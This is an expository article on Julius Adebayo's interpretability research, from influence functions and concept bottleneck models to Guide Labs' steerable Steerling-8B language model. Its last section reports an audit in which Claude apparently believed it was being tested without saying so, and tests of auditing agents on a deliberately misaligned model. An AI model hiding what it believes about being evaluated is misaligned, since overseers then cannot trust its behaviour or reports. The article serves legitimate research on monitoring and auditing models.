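In 2020, Adebayo still saw a use for post-hoc explanations. In their NeurIPS tutorial that year, *Explaining Machine Learning Predictions*, Lakkaraju, Adebayo and Singh advised people to build an interpretable model if it would be accurate enough, and to use post-hoc explanations otherwise. By 2022, Adebayo and his co-authors were calling for "potentially, a completely different paradigm of methods" for finding spurious signals.

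The second half of Adebayo's doctoral thesis is about repairing models. It introduces "model guiding", in which an expert annotates a small audit set with the relevant features as well as the right answers. An optimisation procedure then updates the trained model until it matches the expert on both. Adebayo reports that this can correct mislabelled examples and remove a model's reliance on spurious signals, though it still requires an expert who can say which features should matter.

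The thesis also uses influence functions to find training labels that make a model less fair. Adebayo published this work during the postdoc at Genentech's Prescient Design, with Kyunghyun Cho and Stephen Ra as mentors. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) start from the formula for the influence of a training example z on the error for a test example t:

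I(z, t) = −∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the error with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the training error curves. The formula estimates how the error on t changes if z gets slightly more weight in training. The team replaced the test error with a measure of the model's performance for a particular group. Their version finds training examples that affect that group's result, and did 10 to 40 percent better than methods based only on the model's error.

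They also flipped labels at random to measure the effect of label errors, mainly on calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the cases it rates 70 percent likely turn out to be true. Label errors affected calibration more for smaller groups, whether the errors were in the training data or in the data for the fairness audit. In one income prediction task, flipping 10 percent of the test labels changed the calibration error by at least 20 percent. An audit like the one Adebayo had proposed for banks could therefore give wrong results even if its method were perfect. The paper's more plausible explanation for why training errors affect smaller groups more is that these groups have too few correct examples left to learn from. It also suggests that the larger group ends up with a smaller proportion of wrong training labels, but uniform random flipping affects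 both groups at the same rate. Real labelling errors are often not random, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

The other paper on training data, *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023), groups a model's mistakes by cause. Fulton Wang of Meta and Adebayo contributed equally. The paper defines two mistakes as having the same cause if the same training examples influenced them in the same way. Its method, InfEmbed, represents each example as a list of numbers, usually 100. The dot product of two lists approximates the influence of one example on the other. A standard clustering algorithm then groups test examples with similar lists.

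On a benchmark of 1,235 models with known faults, InfEmbed beat the previous best method in eight of nine settings. On another benchmark, it found 91 percent of the faults, compared with 85 percent for the best competing method, but its false discovery rate was about twice as high, at 0.15. In ImageNet, it grouped mistakes about vine snakes with mistakes about analogue clocks. The training images most responsible for the group all contained a clock hand, which looks rather like a snake.

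Wang and Adebayo's team also returned to the bone X-rays with planted tags, stripes and blurs. They left the test images clean, so the model made mistakes on the class that had carried the signal in training. InfEmbed found those mistakes for all three signals, and about 80 percent of the training images it identified as responsible contained the signal. This is progress on the problem from Adebayo's doctorate, because the user does not have to name the signal first. But the user still needs labelled test data on which the shortcut fails, and must notice what the identified images have in common, which may be harder for a blur than for a tag.

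### How a concept bottleneck works

At Genentech, Adebayo also worked on models that are interpretable by design. A concept bottleneck is a layer that makes a model predict from named concepts that people can understand. An ordinary network for identifying birds predicts the species y directly from a photo x. With a bottleneck, one part of the network, h, turns the photo into concepts such as wing colour and beak shape, and another part, f, predicts the species from those concepts alone, so y = f(h(x)). If the network gets the wing colour wrong, a person can correct it and see whether the predicted species changes.

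A model that generates pictures needs more than a list of concepts, because no list describes everything in a face. Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues presented a solution at a workshop (2023) and developed it in the conference paper *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (2024). Aya Abdelsalam Ismail of Genentech is the first author, and Adebayo is credited as an equal contributor. By the time the conference version appeared, Adebayo had left Genentech, and the paper gave his affiliation as Guide Labs.

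Their layer has two vectors for each concept, w⁺ for present and w⁻ for absent. The network estimates the probability p that the concept is present and passes on the mixture

w = p w⁺ + (1 − p) w⁻

Suppose w⁺ is (2,0), w⁻ is (0,2), and the network assigns smiling a probability p of 0.25. The mixture is then (0.5, 1.5). To make the face smile, the user sets p to 1, which changes the mixture to (2,0), and the rest of the network generates the image from this new mixture. Changing a model's output by raising or lowering a concept inside it, without retraining, is called steering. An extra "unknown" vector represents whatever the named concepts leave out.

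Training rewards the model for producing good pictures and estimating the concepts correctly. It also penalises any overlap in direction between the unknown vector and the concept vectors. Without this penalty, the unknown vector could also encode "smiling", and the user's setting for that concept could have no effect.

But the penalty can't rule this out. Suppose the smiling vector is (1,0) for a smile and (−1,0) for no smile, while the unknown vector is (0,1) and (0,−1) in the same two cases. The vectors are perpendicular in both cases, so the penalty is zero, but the unknown vector can still be used to tell whether the face is smiling. FairML's projection had the same weakness.

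### Steering pictures

Ismail and colleagues added the layer to three kinds of image generator: generative adversarial networks (GANs), variational autoencoders and diffusion models. The number of concepts ranged from 8 for high-resolution faces to 155 for artistic styles, celebrities and fictional characters. Guide Labs describes the work on its website as being at "the billion parameter scale", but the paper gives no parameter counts.

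To measure control, the team generated images without a given concept, switched the concept on, and used a separate classifier to check whether it had appeared. With 40 concepts for faces, the bottleneck GAN succeeded only 23.1 percent of the time, but the better of two standard GANs succeeded just 2.9 percent of the time. On bird photos its lead was small, at 21.3 percent to 18.5 percent.

Success rates also varied widely between concepts. In a version with eight concepts, switching on "male" worked 54 percent of the time, but opening the mouth worked only 8 percent of the time, worse than one of the standard GANs. Removing the overlap penalty cut the average success rate from 25.6 to 19.9 percent. The bottleneck barely changed image quality.

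In a separate check, the team changed "male" and "smiling" in 50 faces from a variational autoencoder and judged by eye that the pictures matched the settings 87 percent of the time. In the classifier test, the same type of model scored only 14 percent for "male" and 19 percent for "smiling". One likely reason is that the classifier test used only images without the concept, while some of the 50 random faces may already have had the right features, so the lower figures are a better measure of steering.

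The approach also needs training images with concept labels, though in one experiment labelling about 20 percent of them was enough. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) criticises such designs for requiring expensive training from scratch.

### Steering proteins

The protein models are larger and much easier to control. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) trained models with 24 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, all with 718 concepts. Ismail again led the work, and Adebayo, already at Guide Labs, is the fourth of eleven authors.

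A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The model learns by filling in hidden letters. Its concepts include the protein's electric charge, its biological function and how strongly it repels water. A single linear layer follows the bottleneck, so a concept's contribution to a predicted letter is its value multiplied by a weight. Anyone can read these weights. For example, acidic amino acids have negative weights for charge and basic ones have positive weights, as a chemist would expect. In the image generators, a deep network follows the bottleneck, so there is no such simple way to calculate a concept's contribution.

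To change a property, the user sets the concept's value and has the model refill about 5 percent of the protein's letters, chosen by a one-step version of integrated gradients. The team added noise during training to make the method's attributions more reliable, as Adebayo and Prescient Design colleagues had recommended in a 2023 workshop paper. Hiding the letters chosen this way made steering twice as effective as hiding letters at random. Feature attribution helps here because the team could check it by its effect on the protein.

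Across 14 properties, the bottleneck model nearly always shifted the property in the requested direction, and by three times as much as other models of the same size. When the team changed water repulsion and charge together, both shifted in the requested direction 94 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent by chance. In a test on siltuximab, an approved antibody drug, the model came second to LaMBO-2, a specialised design model, at reducing water repulsion with at most five edits.

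These tests measured properties that software can calculate directly from the sequence. Water repulsion, for instance, is an average of fixed scores for the amino acids, so a suitable substitution is certain to change it. The tests do not show whether the model can control a property that must be measured in a laboratory, such as how well an antibody binds to its target.

The evidence on how much accuracy the bottleneck loses is also mixed. The team measured perplexity, or how uncertain the model is about each hidden letter; lower is better. At 150 million parameters, the bottleneck model scored 3.20, while two models trained on the same data scored 2.62 and 2.74, though those two also received some of the protein's properties as input. The 3-billion-parameter version scored 2.50, no better than the 650-million-parameter model's 2.48.

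Ismail's team acknowledges that some concept information can remain in the unknown part and that the training data need concept labels. Databases and standard software supplied the labels for proteins. The image paper had already noted that it is not even clear what the concepts should be for ordinary text.

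## Guide Labs and the Steerling-8B language model

Adebayo founded Guide Labs with Aya Abdelsalam Ismail, who had led the concept bottleneck work at Genentech. Adebayo is chief executive and Ismail is chief science officer. The company went through Y Combinator's start-up programme and announced a $9.3 million seed round in November 2024. Its main product is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs released the model in February 2026 and published a full technical paper on it in August.

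### The case against explaining models afterwards

Adebayo explains the reasoning behind the company in the essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024), which he revised in March 2026. Ordinary training rewards a language model only for predicting text. It doesn't constrain how the model organises what it learns, so the model may store one idea in several ways. A post-hoc tool has to assume some structure, and it may produce a convincing picture of that structure whether or not the model uses it, which Adebayo calls "reading tea leaves".

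His main recent example is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the internal activity of a finished model. It represents each pattern of activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and is trained to rebuild the original pattern from them. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and have found features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for emotional states. But Adebayo cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random autoencoders scored as well as trained ones on several standard tests. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points also produced different features.

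This argument is similar to the one behind the randomisation tests at Google and has the same weakness, because a random method can score well when the tests are too easy. The result shows that good scores on those tests are poor evidence for an autoencoder, but it doesn't show that the autoencoder's features are wrong.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) turns the essay's argument into five conditions for a trustworthy explanation. Adebayo supervised the project and is the last author.

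- The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output.
- The explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes one of them.
- Training included changes of that kind, so the model's response to them is meaningful.
- The human description of each variable is accurate.
- The variables account for most of the prediction, and the explanation reports what they leave out.

### Labelling the training text

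A model can only learn named concepts if its training data have concept labels. Databases supplied these labels for proteins, but nothing similar existed for ordinary text, so Guide Labs built an automatic labelling system called Atlas.

The team used Mistral Small 3.1, an existing language model, to tag 44 million short passages with about 10 to 15 tags each, which produced 14 million different tags. They sorted these into 80,000 clusters, threw out the incoherent ones, used Mistral to name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 labels, nearly all for topics, with about 80 for tone. A smaller model then applied the list to the whole training corpus, some 11 billion passages.

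Eight people rated how well possible names for 34 concepts fit the words most typical of each concept's passages. They gave the Atlas names an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written.

The labelling is weaker, so Steerling learned sensible concepts from rather noisy examples. On new passages, the labels had an average relevance of 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means only a tangential connection and 3 a moderate one. These scores came from Mistral, which had also written the tags and names. In the small samples that people checked, their scores were about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's.

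### How a prediction splits into concepts

Most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from left to right. Steerling is a diffusion model, which starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in step by step, in any order.

Guide Labs chose this design partly because it suits integrated gradients, an attribution method that needs a baseline to represent missing information. Steerling's mask token is a natural baseline because it stands for missing text throughout training. But integrated gradients also uses points partway between the mask and the real word, and training doesn't include those points, although Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path as familiar to the model. Masking one word and measuring the change in the output would avoid the problem.

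The concept module comes after the model's 32 main layers. For each position in the text, those layers produce a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. An ordinary model multiplies h by a set of weights for each possible token to get that token's score. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the vectors for the supervised concepts, which have Atlas labels, with each vector multiplied by how active its concept is. The second part, u, is the same kind of sum for 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels during training. The residual, ε, is the remainder. Everything after this point is linear, so multiplying each part by a token's weights gives that part's contribution to the token's score.

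In a toy example with invented numbers, h is (2, 1.5) and the model is scoring the word "guitar", whose weights are (2, 1).

| Part | Activation × vector | Share of h | Contribution to "guitar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised concept, "music" | 0.5 × (3, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 3 |
| Discovered concept | 0.5 × (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Residual | | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| Total | | (2, 1.5) | 5.5 |

If a user switches "music" off and leaves the other parts alone, the score for "guitar" drops from 5.5 to 2.5.

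The contributions add up exactly for any set of vectors, because the residual is defined as the remainder. The exact sum is therefore little evidence that the explanation is good. If the vector for "music" were a meaningless (1, 1), it would contribute 1.5, the residual would become (1.5, 0) and contribute 3, and the total would still be 5.5.

Training therefore has to make the concepts meaningful. It rewards the model for predicting text, matching the Atlas labels, and using the discovered concepts to cover what the supervised ones miss, and it penalises correlation between the two groups. For much of training, the Atlas labels often replace the model's predictions of the supervised concepts, so that the rest of the model learns to use the concepts as labelled.

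### Benchmark scores

Guide Labs trained Steerling on 1.2 trillion tokens, using 320 A100 chips for about 21 days. It then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens to add more mathematics and code and teach it to respond to steering. The company measured all the Steerling results in this section itself and took most of the other models' scores from published reports. The base models' scores cover seven tests and the instruction-tuned versions' scores cover six, so the two columns are not comparable.

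| Model | Base model, average | Instruction-tuned, average |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues say that the other base models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power as Steerling, and that Steerling comes within about 10 percent of their average score. The 10 percent figure is roughly right for the base models, but after instruction tuning, Steerling scores about 26 percent below the average of the other five models.

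Steerling's lead over LLaMA2 and the base DeepSeek model also depends on one test of school mathematics, GSM8K. Steerling scored 44.4 on it, up from 14.0 before the extra training, while LLaMA2 scored 13.1 and DeepSeek 17.4. Without that test, both models would have slightly higher averages than Steerling.

### Whether the cost grows with size

These comparisons mix the effect of the concept module with differences in data and training. Guide Labs has better evidence from training small models with and without the module on the same data. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) had described interpretability as a "fixed tax", a small penalty that does not grow with model size. The August paper tests this on both diffusion models and ordinary left-to-right ones.

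As computing power increased, prediction error fell at least as fast in models with the module as in those without it. This is partly an artefact of the concept library being the same size in every model. The module therefore takes up about 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4 percent in Steerling. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the smallest models perform badly, so the later improvement looks steeper.

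The paper describes the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude of computing power, but the budgets listed in its appendix run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling used roughly 250 times the largest of these budgets. The trend from the small models predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual figure was 2.72. That is fairly close for such a large extrapolation, and there is no sign that the module suddenly starts to reduce performance much more at larger scale. But the paper does not compare Steerling with an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the module, so the loss in performance at that size is still an estimate.

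The other claim is that interpretability improves with scale. All four of the team's measures improved with size across the small models, including how accurately the model detects concepts and how much of each prediction goes through them. But more training does not guarantee improvement. The measure of overlap between supervised and discovered concepts rose sharply late in Steerling's main training run. The extra training lowered it to 1.5, but instruction tuning raised it to 2.9.

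### Steering and harmful outputs

Steerling's first version responded poorly to steering, which in principle should be easy in a model with built-in concepts because nobody has to estimate a concept's vector afterwards. The team added concept vectors to the model's hidden states and had Mistral rate the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. Steering expressed the concept more strongly than naming it in the prompt did (1.07 versus 0.91), but the quality was much lower (0.97 versus 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the team steered.

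Madsen and colleagues concluded that the model could not respond properly to a change it had not encountered in training. They added four short rounds of training on such changes, which raised the concept score to 1.25 and the quality score to 1.06. The combined score was 1.148, about the same as the 1.156 from ordinary prompting on the earlier version. The result supports Adebayo's view that developers must train for the kind of control they want, and it shows that building concepts into the architecture was not enough to provide that control.

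The best-known result comes from Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026). The company gave the base model prompts about weapons, self-harm and other dangerous subjects, and 80 percent led to harmful answers. The rate fell to 29 percent when the company suppressed the concepts behind those answers and copied in the pattern of concept activity from the sentence "I cannot help with that". According to the company, this beat fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples.

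The fine-tuned model in that comparison was a LLaMA model, not Steerling, so the two methods started from different models. A more serious problem is that copying in a refusal could make the model refuse almost anything. Guide Labs reports no test on harmless prompts, which would show whether the method distinguishes dangerous requests from ordinary ones. The experiment, which the company calls an initial evaluation, shows that the concepts can change the model's behaviour a great deal, but not that they make a usable safety filter.

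Steerling can also search its training data for passages that resemble an output. In the essay, Adebayo says this reveals which documents "drove" the output, but the August paper claims only similarity. The search translates Steerling's hidden states into the format of a different model and looks for the nearest matches among the 11 billion passages. If Steerling gives bomb-making instructions, the search may find a similar guide in the data, but removing that guide might not change the output. In earlier work, Adebayo used influence functions to try to estimate the effect of removing training data, which Madsen and colleagues consider intractable at this scale.

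### How much the concepts explain

A concept may carry information that its name leaves out. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The calculation would correctly show how much the concept affected the output, but a reader would draw the wrong conclusion from the name.

To check the names, the team listed the tokens that each concept's vector favours most and had Mistral rate how well they matched the name. Steerling averaged 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means a partial match and 4 a good match with some noise. In smaller models, phasing out the Atlas labels completely during pretraining cut this score from about 3.7 to 2.6, so the labels do shape what the concepts mean. But this check would probably miss the gender problem, because a concept could favour words like "goal" and "referee" and still become more active when the text is about men.

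Information can also bypass the concepts through the residual. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 88 percent of the contributions to the base model's predictions. That figure combines supervised and discovered concepts, so it does not show how much comes from the ones with Atlas labels. It also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. If the supervised concepts contribute 10, the discovered ones −9 and the residual 1, the concepts' share is counted as 95 percent, although the concepts together add 1 to the final score, the same as the residual.

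Guide Labs replies that the model works without the residual. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. In the August paper, though, smaller models trained without a residual did much worse, scoring about 31 percent instead of 36 on a sentence-completion test. Both results can be true if the residual matters mainly during training. The design Ismail and Adebayo described in December 2025 had no residual in its formula, and Steerling includes one as a concession to performance.

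The module also explains only the last step. It can show that "music" raised the score for "guitar", but not how the 32 layers before it activated "music". Madsen and colleagues accept this and say they do not claim that people can understand the entire model. They partly address the problem by using integrated gradients to find which words in the prompt activated a concept. This would help the analyst in Adebayo's master's thesis, who wanted to know whether a bank's model relied on gender, but it brings back a method that itself needs checking. Most of the concepts are also topics, and listing them does not show a chain of reasoning.

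Finally, Steerling is far behind the best models of 2026. It has had no reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to train models for reasoning and long tasks. The module would make up less than 1 percent of a frontier-sized model, so its size is unlikely to be the obstacle to scaling up. It is less clear whether the concepts would keep their meanings during reinforcement learning, since even instruction tuning increased their overlap. Madsen and colleagues present Steerling as evidence that the approach is viable, which is a reasonable claim for a model of this size.

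### Post-hoc tools in 2026

Meanwhile, post-hoc methods have improved. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic used to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One language model describes the audited model's internal activity in writing, and another tries to rebuild the activity from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

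In the audit, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. The team supported these findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and those agents did better than agents without it. This second test resembles Adebayo's experiments with planted bugs, and here a post-hoc explanation helped.

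Adebayo's warning still applies to the individual descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that training does not explicitly reward them for being faithful, and a fluent paragraph may be more persuasive than a saliency map. But the results count against the essay's stronger claim that a post-hoc tool can be reliable only if its users understand how the model was trained, because the agents could succeed without seeing the misaligned model's training data.
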